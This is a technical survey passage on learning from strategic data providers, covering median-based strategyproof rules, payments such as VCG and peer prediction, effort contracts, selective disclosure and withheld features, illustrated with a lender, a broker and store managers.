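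To avoid the lower bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can set the average level of each feature independently, so that any combination of friendliness and detail, for example, is possible. Their algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, estimates each labeler's weights by maximum likelihood and draws a region of uncertainty around them. It takes the median weight across labelers for each feature, then chooses the behavior with the highest reward under the least favorable medians that the regions allow.

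If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, it would set each feature to its highest or lowest level, depending on the sign of the median reported weight. The algorithm would then be a majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating a weight would change nothing, and reporting the wrong sign could only hurt the labeler. When the weights are estimated, some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. This result requires comparisons that are informative about everything the model might do, because a lie could push the model far from the best behavior.

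The assumption about features is essential, because without it a labeler can gain by misreporting her weights. Suppose A and B from the first example are the only possible responses, and three labelers have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375. The first labeler prefers B, which she values at 0.75, to A, which she values at 0.70. If she reports a weight of 0 for the second feature, the median for that feature falls to 0, and B is chosen because it scores 0.375 and A scores 0.25. Real responses also have features that limit one another. For example, an answer cannot be both very short and exhaustive.

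Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges to the best policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. Their bound on the loss has one term proportional to 1/√k and another proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons from each. To double the number of labelers without increasing the second term, the learner would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

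The first term also depends on the median weight being close to the mean weight when there are many labelers. The preprint derives this from the assumption that extreme weights are rare, but that assumption is not enough. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so more of the feature would raise the average reward. The median is −1, so the algorithm minimizes the feature, however many labelers take part. A learner that accounted for the minority's stronger feelings would give every labeler a reason to exaggerate.

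### A learner with aims of its own

A strategyproof rule gives a provider a reason to report the label he wants, even if that differs from the true one. If every store manager wants five shirts more than she needs, the median of their reports will be five too high, however many stores there are. Subtracting five would not help headquarters, for the same reason that subtracting a known bias did not help the lender with a single broker.

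Pooling helps when the biases differ. Suppose three brokers have seen the same records, and their ideal income weights are 0.10 below, 0.05 above and 0.20 above the lender's. The median of the weights they request is then only 0.05 too high. The lender might do even better by checking the brokers' reports against one another.

The learner can also build its own preferences into the rule. The convex penalty that Chen and colleagues allow could be the distance from a hypothesis the learner favors, perhaps one fitted to a trusted sample or suggested by an outside adviser. When the learner is choosing a single number, such a penalty amounts to adding the learner's own reports to those of the providers. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Moulin that, in this case, every strategyproof rule that treats n providers alike takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, some of which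 may be infinite.

Suppose headquarters has its own forecast of 11 shirts and adds it as two votes to the managers' reports of 10, 12 and 20. The median falls from 12 to 11. If the managers had reported 15, 16 and 20, the median with the two votes would be 15, so managers who agree that the forecast is too low can overrule it. As long as headquarters has fewer votes than the managers, the result stays within the range of their reports, however bad the forecast is. This also means that a good forecast cannot correct a shared bias that puts every report above the right number.

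With a single provider there are two fixed numbers, which act as a floor and a cap. If they are 0 and 0.9, the median of those numbers and the broker's request is his request, limited to the range from 0 to 0.9. A cap of 0.9 is also the lender's best choice when the bias is 0.1.

These results also assume that each provider knows what he wants regardless of the others' data, an assumption Dekel and colleagues state explicitly. A broker who wants the true weight plus 0.1, but holds only some of the records, does not know what number that is. Under a median rule with two other brokers, his request decides the outcome only when it lies between theirs. Its being between theirs would be evidence about their records, so the request that looks best from his own records alone may not be the best one to make.

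## Paying for honest data

The rules so far have limited what the broker could gain by lying, without changing his aims. With payments, the lender can change those aims.

Suppose again that the lender scores applicants on income alone. It fits a weight r to the broker's report and deploys r, while the broker wants it to deploy w* + b, where w* is the true weight. To compare payments with losses, assume that one unit of squared error is worth one unit of money to each party.

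### A price on higher weights

The lender can charge the broker 2b for each unit by which his report raises the weight. His total cost is then

(r − w* − b)² + 2br,

which is smallest at r = w*. At the true weight, a slightly higher report reduces his loss at a rate of 2b, and the price takes back exactly that much. With b = 0.1 the price is 0.2 per unit, so a report of 0.6 costs him 0.12. The lender needs no test data, and it has to commit only to the price, because it wants to follow an honest report anyway.

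The lender can also give the broker a fixed fee of 0.1, the average charge under the uniform prior, so that the broker's net payment averages zero. The broker has to accept these terms before he sees the data. If he already knew that w* was 0.9, he would expect to pay 0.18 and get back only 0.1.

The price works only if the lender knows b. If b is 0.1 but the lender believes it is 0.2 and charges 0.4 per unit, the reported weight is 0.1 too low. This is as bad as charging nothing, which would have made the reported weight 0.1 too high.

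Honesty is much more expensive if the lender can pay the broker but not charge him. The lender must then reward low reports, for instance by paying 2b(1 − r). With b = 0.1 and a uniform prior, this costs 0.1 on average, more than the 0.083 the lender would lose by ignoring the broker. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) studies this case for a principal that can commit to payments but not to its decision. It shows that a contract that makes the agent fully honest always exists but is never the principal's best choice.

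Under the best contract in their model, the learner pays for exact reports in one part of the range and pays nothing in the rest. For example, the lender could pay 0.01 + 0.2(0.2 − r) for reports up to 0.2. For higher reports it pays nothing and learns only whether w* is below or above 0.4, so it deploys 0.3 or 0.7. Its expected loss is 0.019 and its average payment is 0.006, for a total of 0.025, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium without payments. A lender with much more at stake than the broker would buy exact reports over a larger part of the range.

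### A penalty based on test data

A lender that doesn't know b can use test data instead. Suppose a few records of its own give an estimate ŵ of the true weight that is noisy but right on average, and it charges the broker β(r − ŵ)². If the estimate has variance V and the broker cannot predict its error, his expected cost is

(r − w* − b)² + β(r − w*)² + βV.

The minimum is at r = w* + b/(1 + β). With b = 0.1 and β = 4, the weight is only 0.02 too high, and the lender's loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0004. The penalty has the same effect as the cost of forging payslips in the earlier example, but the lender chooses the size of the penalty.

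The noise in the estimate adds a constant to the broker's expected cost, so it does not change his report. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the lender used the estimate directly, its loss would be 0.01, the same as if it trusted the broker without payments. If the lender instead based the broker's penalty on the estimate, its loss would fall to 0.0004.

However, the broker has to pay for the noise, and a higher β makes this more expensive.

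| Penalty rate β | Remaining shift | Learner's loss | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.042 |
| 99 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.99 |

The lender can refund the average penalty as a fixed fee, but the actual penalty varies. If the estimate's error is normally distributed, the penalty at β = 99 has a standard deviation of about 1.4. An honest report leaves the broker only 0.01 worse off than getting his ideal weight, so the penalty would expose him to a risk far larger than the disagreement.

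A high β also makes bias in the test data matter more. If the estimate is too high by a on average, the reported weight is too high by (b + βa)/(1 + β). With b = 0.1, β = 4 and a = 0.05, the weight is too high by 0.06, compared with 0.02 if the estimate were unbiased.

The price removes the shift completely only if the lender knows b. The penalty doesn't require knowing b, but it only reduces the shift. The lender can combine them by charging a price based on a guess b̂ and adding the penalty, which leaves a shift of (b − b̂)/(1 + β). For a bias between 0.05 and 0.15, a guess of 0.1 and β = 4 leave a shift of at most 0.01 in either direction.

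Both schemes depend only on the fitted weight, so they give the broker no reason to send the true records rather than invented ones that yield the same weight.

### Charging each provider for the others' losses

When several providers pool their data, the learner can charge each of them for the loss it imposes on the others. Dekel and colleagues use a general method named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves (VCG). The learner runs ERM on the reports, then charges each provider the total loss of the others, measured on the labels those others reported. It may also refund each provider an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

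A provider's total cost is her own loss plus everyone else's, minus a refund she can't influence. ERM minimises the sum of the losses on the reported data, so if she reports honestly, it minimises her total cost.

In the example of the three stores that need 10, 12 and 20 shirts, the third manager could raise the mean from 14 to 20 by claiming to need 38. Under squared loss, this lie reduces her own loss from 36 to zero but raises the other two managers' total loss from 20 to 164. If she has to pay an amount equal to their total loss, the lie increases her payment by 144, which is more than the 36 she gains from it.

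The refund is commonly set to the lowest total loss the others could have had without her. Without the third manager, headquarters would send 11 shirts and the other two would lose 2 in total instead of 20. When everybody is honest, she therefore pays 20 − 2 = 18, the first manager pays 8, and the second pays 2.

The method is strategyproof for any loss function. Headquarters can keep squared loss and the mean without risking up to three times the minimum loss, as it would under project-and-fit. As with the rules without payments, the guarantee is only approximate if the providers care about more cases than the learner sampled.

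However, the payments do not balance, because headquarters collects 28 from the three managers and cannot simply share it out among them. If it did, each manager's share would depend on her own report. Dekel and colleagues also point out that the payments have no upper limit and that there is no obvious way to ensure that everyone wants to take part. A store manager may have no choice, but someone hired by a search company to score web pages can refuse a job if they might have to pay the company.

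Providers can also collude. Suppose the first two managers each understate their needs by 2, reporting 8 and 10. The mean falls to about 12.7. The first manager's total cost, including her payment, falls from 24 to 18, and the second's falls from 6 to 4. Neither could have gained by lying alone, but each one's lie reduces the other's payment.

VCG minimises the sum of everyone's losses, which isn't what a learner with its own aims wants. If it gave the broker's and the lender's losses equal weight, it would choose w* + b/2, halfway between their ideals. The broker would have to pay the lender's loss, which the lender cannot calculate without knowing w*. The lender could estimate the loss from test data, which would give the penalty scheme with β = 1.

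### Paying for agreement with other data

A learner without test data can compare each provider's report with the others'. Economists call this *peer prediction*. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with introducing it as a way to get truthful information when that information can't be verified.

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply the idea to whole datasets. They assume that the datasets are independent of one another once one knows the unknown parameter θ, and that the learner can calculate how probable each value of θ is given any dataset. Provider i, who reports Dᵢ while the others report D₋ᵢ, gets the score

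log Σ p(θ | Dᵢ) p(θ | D₋ᵢ) / p(θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Under the independence assumption, the sum equals the probability of the others' data given his report, divided by their probability without it. The score is therefore high if his report would have helped to predict what the others sent.

Suppose income is either a strong or a weak predictor of repayment, with equal probability. The broker's records make "strong" 80% probable, and a second provider's dataset points to the right answer 70% of the time. The broker's records therefore raise the chance that the second dataset points to "strong" from 50% to 62%. If it does, his score is log(0.62/0.50), about 0.215. If it doesn't, his score is log(0.38/0.50), about −0.274. His average score is 0.029. If he invents records that make "strong" 95% probable, he gains more when the second dataset agrees and loses more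 when it disagrees, and his average falls to 0.021.

An honest provider's average score, over all the datasets he might hold, is the *mutual information* between his data and the other providers' data, which measures how much each reveals about the other. He cannot raise it by altering his data, because no alteration can add information about θ. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but it would also be one if the learner paid everyone the same fixed amount. So Chen and colleagues also ask when the score is *sensitive*, meaning that a report leading to the wrong conclusion about θ earns strictly less than an honest one. If θ has a finite number m of possible values, it is enough that different values produce different data and that the other providers together hold at least m − 1 records.

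For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, they say the score may detect only copied or withheld records. This seems too pessimistic. Suppose the unknown mean has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and two providers each hold one record that equals the unknown mean plus noise of variance 1. A provider whose record is x expects the other's to be x/2, with a variance of 1.5. If he reports x + z, his expected score falls by z²/12, which is positive for any false report.

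These results assume that the other providers report accurately. If the others' reports carry no information about θ, the score is zero whatever he sends, so he has no reason to be honest. Providers can even earn more by coordinating their lies than by telling the truth. Suppose both providers always send invented records that make "strong" 95% probable, and no dataset could make it more probable. Each then scores 0.59, about twenty times the honest broker's average, and neither gains by changing his report. Chen and colleagues write that sensitivity guarantees correct conclusions in equilibrium, but their definition covers only cases in which everyone else's report already leads to the right conclusion.

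Another proposed version is for learners who buy fresh data every day. It rewards a provider if his report matches other providers' data from the same day better than their data from the next day. A lie that is the same every day matches both equally well, so it earns nothing extra.

The score can be negative or extremely large. To stay within a budget and never charge anyone, Chen and colleagues rescale it to run from zero to a maximum payment. Someone with no data can then earn money by submitting fake records, and earn more by opening several accounts.

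*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different comparison, based on a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. When each record is a single number, such as income, the learner picks one record at random from the others' data and calculates what fraction of their remaining records are no higher. It then uses Bayes' rule to predict this fraction from the provider's report, and the provider's penalty is the square of the prediction error. An expected value minimises expected squared error, so the provider does best if the learner bases its prediction on his true data.

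More data also reduces the penalty. If incomes vary continuously and the other providers have 1,000 records for the comparison, the upper bound on an honest provider's average penalty falls from 0.017 when it supplies 10 records to 0.002 when it supplies 100. For text and images, the learner applies the same steps to numerical features that a neural network extracts.

To avoid needing a prior, Clinton and colleagues replace the Bayesian prediction with the actual fraction in the provider's records, to which the learner can add some of the other providers' records. Honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium, and the possible gain from lying shrinks as the datasets grow. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because their bound on the gain is at least as large as an honest provider's entire average penalty. The penalty is never negative, so nobody could gain more than that anyway, and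 a liar might still avoid most of his penalty.

In their simulations with yes-or-no data, three standard statistical tests each gave a lower penalty for at least one way of adding fake records, while the Bayesian version of their method did not. They also tried the version without a prior on 100 providers with 500 sentences each. When one provider added 500 sentences written by a small language model, its average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. The standard tests also penalised these fakes, so this experiment does not show that the new method catches them better.

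### Paying for effort

A provider may also have to gather the data first, and the learner may be unable to see how much work that took. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a provider who pays α for each record, trains a classifier on n of them and hands it over. The learner measures its accuracy on test data that it has kept hidden. The expected accuracy is

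1 − θ − d/nᵖ,

where θ is now the error of the best possible classifier, d reflects how complex the method is, and p determines how fast the extra error falls with more data.

The learner pays c times the measured accuracy. The provider cares about his average pay, so noise in the measurement doesn't change how many records he collects. The learner can therefore use a single test example, paying c if the classifier gets it right and nothing otherwise.

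Suppose θ = 0.1, d = 10, p = 1 and α = 0.00001, and the learner's utility is the accuracy minus the payment. If the learner could observe the provider's work, it would order 1,000 records for 0.01 and get an accuracy of 0.89, for a utility of 0.88. When it can't, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recommend paying the provider a share c = 1/4 of the accuracy. The provider then collects 500 records, which gives an accuracy of 0.88 and leaves the learner with a utility of 0.66. They prove that a contract of this form always secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the utility the learner could get if it could observe everything.

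The recommended contract pays the provider 0.22, far more than the 0.005 he spends on records. With c = 0.03 he would collect only 173 records, but the accuracy would still be 0.84 and the learner's utility 0.82. However, the learner would need to know d, θ and α to find this value of c, whereas the recommended share depends only on p and on how the learner values money, provided that records are cheap enough and the best possible error isn't too high.

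If the learner doesn't know the best possible error, the provider can collect too little data and blame the poor result on a hard problem. If the provider does know it, the best contract pays the provider more than the data costs on easy problems, to remove the incentive to pretend they are hard. The contract also requires less data on hard problems, which makes pretending less attractive.

### When the provider also cares about the model

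Chen, Clinton, Ananthakrishnan and their colleagues mostly assume that the provider cares only about the payment and the cost of collecting data. The broker also cares about the model, so a payment that would make an indifferent provider honest may be too small to make him honest.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who has a stake in the decision her forecast affects. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster gains if the mayor chooses the hall. Suppose she gains $50, and the mayor chooses the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 40%. The mayor pays her by a quadratic scoring rule, under which reporting q when she believes p lowers her expected payment by k(q − p)².

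If she believes the chance of rain is 30%, she has to overstate it by slightly more than 0.1 to change the decision, which costs her about 0.01k. So the mayor needs k to be at least $5,000 to keep her honest. With k at $5,000, she still lies if she believes the chance is 35%, because lying then costs her only about $12.50. To keep her honest at 39%, k would have to be $500,000.

If the mayor knows about the $50, he can pay her $50 whenever he chooses the park. The decision then makes no difference to her, so any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty earns more than any other report) will keep her honest. Boutilier proves more generally that the payment and the expert's own stake in the decision must together form such a rule. For cases where the decision maker doesn't know the stake exactly, Boutilier derives limits on how far the expert will misreport, and recommends making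 the penalty steepest near the beliefs at which the decision changes. Like the lender, the mayor can cancel a bias he knows, or limit one he doesn't know with a penalty that is large compared with the stake.

For the broker, let each unit of squared distance from his target be worth λ in money. The penalty then leaves a shift of λb/(λ + β), so to reduce the shift to δ the lender must set

β = λ(b/δ − 1).

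Suppose λ is $1 million and b is 0.1, so that an honest weight costs the broker $10,000 compared with his ideal. To reduce the shift to 0.01, the lender needs a β of $9 million. If the lender's test estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the average penalty is about $91,000, or nine times what the broker loses by being honest. Paying for accuracy has the same limitation. If the lender measured performance by the squared error of the weight and gave the broker a quarter share of it, the effect would be the same as setting β = λ/4, which would leave a shift of 0.08.

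Peer prediction can fail more badly, because the other providers may also care about the model. Take the two providers with one normally distributed record each. The learner believes their reports and deploys its best estimate of the unknown mean, which is a third of their sum. It pays each provider their score, in the same units as their losses. If one provider wants the estimate to be 0.1 higher and the other is honest, the estimate ends up 0.057 too high, so the payment removes almost half of the shift.

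If both providers want the estimate to be 0.1 above the true value, each exaggerates his record by 0.24 in equilibrium, and the estimate is 0.16 too high. This is more than either wants, and worse than the error of 0.1 that would result without payments. With payments, each provider earns more by matching the other's exaggeration. Because the score gives his record only half weight in predicting the other's, he has to exaggerate twice as much to match.

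If the second provider wants the estimate 0.1 lower instead, the two shift their records by 0.13 in opposite directions, and the estimate is exactly right. Without the payments, they would keep exaggerating in opposite directions without limit.

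## Genuine data, selectively shown

Much of the broker's power to mislead the lender comes from his freedom to invent records. He loses that freedom if, for instance, every record carries an employer's digital signature. But he can still choose which records to send, so the lender may receive genuine data that misrepresent the full set of records.

### Why silence gives the provider away

Suppose the broker's files establish the income weight exactly, and he can send either all of them or nothing. The true weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and for now he wants the lender to deploy as high a weight as possible. If the lender learned nothing from silence, it would deploy the average, 0.5, and every broker with a true weight above 0.5 would send his files. Silence would then come only from brokers below 0.5, whose weights average 0.25. Brokers between 0.25 and 0.5 would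 then send their files too, the average among those still silent would fall to 0.125, and so on down to zero. In equilibrium every broker discloses, which economists call *unravelling*.

The argument comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can be as vague as he likes, but he can't report anything false. Since he can always disclose everything, he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality. The buyer's estimates are therefore never lower than the full data support. They are also right on average, so any that were too high would have to be offset by others that were too low. Since none are too low, every estimate must equal what the full data support.

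Unravelling requires that the broker be unable to fake the files, because otherwise brokers with low weights would send false ones. Sending the files must also be free. If it costs a broker as much as a 0.05 reduction in the weight would, brokers with true weights below 0.1 stay silent and the lender deploys 0.05 for them. Finally, the lender must act on what it infers. Babbling is also an equilibrium here, but Milgrom considers it unreasonable, since a buyer who did receive precise data would want to use them.

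The lender also has to know the direction of the bias, though not its size. A broker who wants 0.1 more than the true weight prefers silence only if it leads to a weight above the true one. The true weights of silent brokers are therefore always below the weight the lender deploys after silence, so the lender has to keep lowering it. But suppose half of all brokers want 0.1 more than the true weight, half want 0.1 less, and the lender can't tell them apart. If it deploys 0.5 after silence, brokers in the first group stay silent when their true weight is between 0.3 and 0.5, and those in the second when it is between 0.5 and 0.7. These weights average 0.5, so the lender has no reason to change its response, and a fifth of brokers stay silent.

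Finally, the lender must know there is something to withhold. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and acknowledges that this is extreme.

### When the provider may have no data

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts when releasing them would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast.

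Suppose a quarter of brokers have no usable files, while the rest know the true weight and want the lender to deploy as high a weight as possible. In equilibrium, the lender deploys a weight of 1/3 when a broker shows no files, and informed brokers withhold any true weight below that. Out of 100 brokers, 25 have no files, and their true weights average 1/2. Another 25 hide weights between 0 and 1/3, which average 1/6. The average for all 50 is 1/3, as the lender assumed.

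If a share u of brokers have no files, informed brokers withhold true weights below √u/(1 + √u). This limit falls slowly as u shrinks. Even if only 1% of brokers have no files, informed brokers with true weights below 0.09 can pass as brokers without files. This also hurts the brokers who really have no files, because the lender would deploy 1/2 for them if it could recognise them.

A broker who wants the lender to deploy only 0.1 more than the true weight behaves differently. With a quarter of brokers uninformed, the lender deploys 0.44 after silence, and the broker withholds true weights between 0.24 and 0.44. If the true weight is 0.1, he discloses it, because his target of 0.2 is much closer to 0.1 than to 0.44.

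### The largest of four values

A provider can also send some of its data and keep the rest. Suppose it draws four values uniformly between 0 and 1 and shows only the largest. The largest is below x only if all four are, which has probability x⁴. The largest value therefore averages 0.8, while a single random value would average 0.5.

Suppose the learner knows that the range has length 1, but not where it starts, and wants to estimate its midpoint. If the learner knows the provider drew four values, it can subtract 0.3 from the one it sees and be right on average. If it wrongly believes the provider drew only one, it subtracts nothing, and its estimate is 0.3 too high on average. If it wrongly believes the provider drew nine, it subtracts 0.4, and its estimate is 0.1 too low on average.

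With the right correction, the largest of four values is more useful than a single random one, because it is usually close to the top of the range. Its mean squared error is 0.027, compared with 0.083 for a random value. But if the learner thinks the value is equally likely to be the largest of one draw or of nine, its best correction is to subtract 0.2, which is off by 0.2 in either case. The mean squared error is then 0.086, slightly worse than with a random value.

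In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask when selection helps a learner who knows how many values the provider drew. In their model, the provider must show a fixed number of values and always wants the learner to choose a higher action, so in equilibrium it shows the largest values and the learner expects this.

The largest of four values can be more or less informative than a random one, depending on the shape of the noise. If each value is an unknown mean plus normally distributed noise, the largest has about half the variance of a random value. With exponential noise, it has 1.42 times the variance. Exponential noise only adds to the unknown quantity, so the smallest values are the most informative, and a provider who shows only the largest hides them.

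Di Tillio and colleagues study decisions in which a higher unknown quantity calls for a higher action. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. They prove that when the learner sees one value, more selection helps in every such decision if log(−log F) is concave, and harms if it is convex. In the borderline case, the Gumbel distribution, taking the largest of k values only adds log k to the noise.

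Uniform noise satisfies neither condition, so the effect of selection depends on the decision. Suppose the range starts at either 0 or 0.1, and the learner wants to reject 11% of providers whose range starts at 0. If each provider shows one random value, the learner sets the cutoff at 0.11 and also rejects 1% of providers whose range starts at 0.1. If each shows the largest of four values, the cutoff has to be 0.58, and the learner rejects 5% of them.

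With normal noise, the learner can estimate the unknown mean from the largest draw with an error that shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows, but with logistic noise some uncertainty always remains. Even with normal noise, showing only the largest draw is a very inefficient use of data. If single draws have a variance of 1, the largest of 100 has a variance of about 0.18, while the average of all 100 has a variance of 0.01.

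Di Tillio and colleagues apply the result to a researcher who knows how patients would fare without a treatment, gives it to the healthiest and uses the sickest as controls. If outcomes are normally distributed, readers can learn more from this trial than from one with random assignment. This requires that the treatment help everyone equally and that readers know the distribution of untreated outcomes and how many patients the researcher chose from. Readers who assume that the assignment was random will overestimate the benefit.

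### How many records separate good sources from bad

In *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) consider a learner who has to accept or reject a source after seeing a few records that the source's advocate has picked. Their main example is a department chair who has time to read only some of a job candidate's papers and lets a colleague who favors the candidate choose which ones.

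Suppose each candidate has 50 papers and the chair reads one. If 5% of a good candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 0.5% of a bad candidate's, the colleague can find an excellent paper for 92% of good candidates and 22% of bad ones. The colleague's search helps the chair, since a random paper from either candidate would seldom be excellent. If instead the shares are 95% for good candidates and 5% for bad ones, the colleague can find an excellent paper for almost every good candidate but also for 92% of bad ones, so the chair would do better with a random paper.

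Zhang et al. suggest making the test harder by adding an irrelevant requirement, such as a particular kind of letter at a certain place in the text. If one paper in twenty meets it by chance, the colleague can find an excellent paper that also meets it for 91% of good candidates but only 12% of bad ones. The chair has to know roughly how many papers each candidate has, because 71% of bad candidates would pass if they had 500 papers instead of 50.

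The best possible test depends on the largest *likelihood ratio*, r, which is the most times more common any kind of record is in a good source than in a bad one. Suppose the learner is shown one record from a very large collection and accepts the source only if the record falls in a narrow category with this ratio. If a good source has λ such records on average, a bad source has λ/r. The good source has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−λ), and the bad source with probability 1 − e^(−λ/r). A learner who accepts 92% of good sources therefore also accepts 12% of bad ones if r = 19, as in the second example, and 72% if r = 2.

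Seeing more records helps quickly. Zhang and colleagues prove that with m records from a very large collection, some rule has an error probability of at most

exp(−m(1 − 1/√r)²/2).

To guarantee an error below 1%, the learner needs 16 records if r is 19, 37 if r is 4, and 108 if r is 2. Fewer may be enough, since the formula is only an upper bound.

Asking for the best records isn't always the right rule. In another of their examples, records come in two types, which are equally common in a good source. One kind of bad source yields the first type 99% of the time, and another yields the second type 99% of the time. Each source has ten records and shows two. If the learner insists on seeing one of each type, it accepts 99.8% of good sources and fewer than 10% of bad ones.

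### Applicants who leave out features

A loan applicant can also leave out part of her record. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner who has honest training data but must classify people who may hide some of their features. Its example is a college that can't tell whether an applicant who reports one test score took only that test or is hiding a bad score on another.

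In an invented example, 50 loan applicants have high incomes. Thirty have never borrowed and have no credit record, and 18 of them would repay. The other 20 have bad credit records, and 3 of them would repay. The lender would like to accept the first group and reject the second, making 12 + 3 = 15 errors. But the second group can hide their records and pass for the first. The lender then accepts everybody and makes 12 + 17 = 29 errors. Rejecting all 50 would be better, with 21 errors, although most of those without a record would repay.

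Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier *truthful* if nobody can turn a rejection into an acceptance by hiding features. The lender loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, because any other classifier gives the same results as a truthful one once people hide features in response. For example, the rule that led to 29 errors gives the same results as accepting all 50.

They prove that every truthful classifier is a maximum over simpler ones. Each simpler classifier uses a fixed subset of the features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them, and the learner accepts a person if at least one of these classifiers does. Hiding a feature cannot help a person, because it only makes some of the classifiers reject her and leaves the others unchanged. Conversely, any truthful classifier can be split up in this way. For each subset of features, take the decision the classifier would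 make if a person showed only that subset. Because the classifier is truthful, none of these decisions can be better for her than the one she gets by showing everything, so their maximum is the original decision.

If the learner knows how common each combination of features and labels is, it can find the best truthful classifier by solving a *minimum-cut* problem. The problem uses a network of pipes from a source to a drain, with a junction for each combination of features. The pipe from the source to a junction has a capacity equal to the number of people there who should be rejected, and the pipe from the junction to the drain has a capacity equal to the number who should be accepted. The learner must cut enough pipes to stop the flow. Cutting the first pipe means accepting everyone at that junction, and cutting the second means rejecting them, so the total capacity of the cut pipes is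 the number of errors. If people at one junction can pass for people at another by hiding features, a pipe of infinite capacity runs from the first junction to the second, which prevents the learner from rejecting the first group while accepting the second. In the loan example, the minimum cut has a capacity of 3 + 18 = 21.

The minimum cut works poorly when there are so many features that most new applicants have combinations the learner has never seen. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore propose two alternatives. The first, *hill-climbing*, trains one classifier for each of several subsets of features, repeatedly refitting each to the applicants all the others reject. The second is a logistic regression with no negative coefficients. Every feature is at least zero and a missing one counts as zero, so hiding a feature can never raise the score.

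They tested these methods on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, after deleting 20% of the values at random to represent information that was missing but not deliberately withheld. They compared the results with those of two standard methods. One fits separate models for different sets of available features, and the other fills each gap with a typical value. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The methods that used all the features first grouped the numerical ones into bands.

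| Method and applicants' behavior | Features | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, honest | 4 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Separate models, strategic | 4 | 54.5 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| Hill-climbing, either | 4 | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Filling gaps, honest | all | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Filling gaps, strategic | all | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
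| Restricted regression, either | all | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |

When applicants are honest, the truthful methods are at most three percentage points less accurate than the standard ones, but strategic withholding often makes the standard methods little better than guessing. With four features and no bands, however, the standard method of filling gaps was as accurate as hill-climbing in Australia and Poland even when applicants were strategic, because the typical values used to fill the gaps happened to count against applicants, so they had little to gain by hiding anything.

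The strategic figures assume that every applicant knows the classifier and finds the best features to hide. In Hagenbach and Salas's experiment, participants found the best set in only about a third of rounds, so the damage in practice may well be smaller, at least until applicants learn from experience or buy advice. Training on honest data without allowing for strategic behavior is still risky. Zhang and Conitzer's *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* shows that plain ERM has no useful guarantee when people can change their features in predefined ways to get a better outcome.

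### Registration, fixed sample sizes and complete logs

A lender can correct for selection if it knows what the broker selected from. The broker can't credibly disclose this after seeing the data, but he can commit beforehand by registering a plan stating whom he will survey, what he will record and when he will finish. If he then sends nothing, the lender knows he is probably hiding something. In the example where a quarter of brokers had no files, those brokers would have no registered plan either. The lender could deploy 1/2 for them, and unravelling would force the others to disclose.

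This works only if the lender can see every plan a broker has registered. Otherwise, the broker could register nine surveys and again show only the best one. He could also collect data privately and register the survey only if he liked the result, so the lender should accept only records reliably dated after the registration.

The plan should also fix the number of records. The learner then knows whether to subtract 0.3 or 0.4 from the largest value, and the provider can't keep collecting data until a suitable value turns up. A provider who keeps drawing values between 0 and 1 until one exceeds 0.9 needs only ten draws on average.

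The learner may also want to limit how many records it receives. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a learner who pays for each value it examines, while the provider pays to collect them. If collecting costs little enough and the noise is normal, the learner does better by asking for one value and letting the provider select it than by examining any number of random values. The learner also does better than if the provider disclosed every value, since it would then have to pay to examine them all. The learner doesn't need to observe how many values the provider collected, but it must know the provider's costs well enough to work out the number.

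If the learner can examine everything, a complete log makes Milgrom's extreme assumption realistic. For example, the lender could require a system that gives each loan application a serial number on arrival. A gap in the numbers then reveals a missing record, and the lender can assume the worst about it. Somebody other than the broker has to run the system, because the broker could leave applications out of the log.

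A log can help with missing features even if it doesn't contain their values. If a credit bureau tells the lender only whether an applicant has a credit record, the 20 applicants with bad records can no longer pass for people who have never borrowed. The lender can accept the 30 who have no record and reject anyone who hides one, which reduces its errors from 21 to 15.

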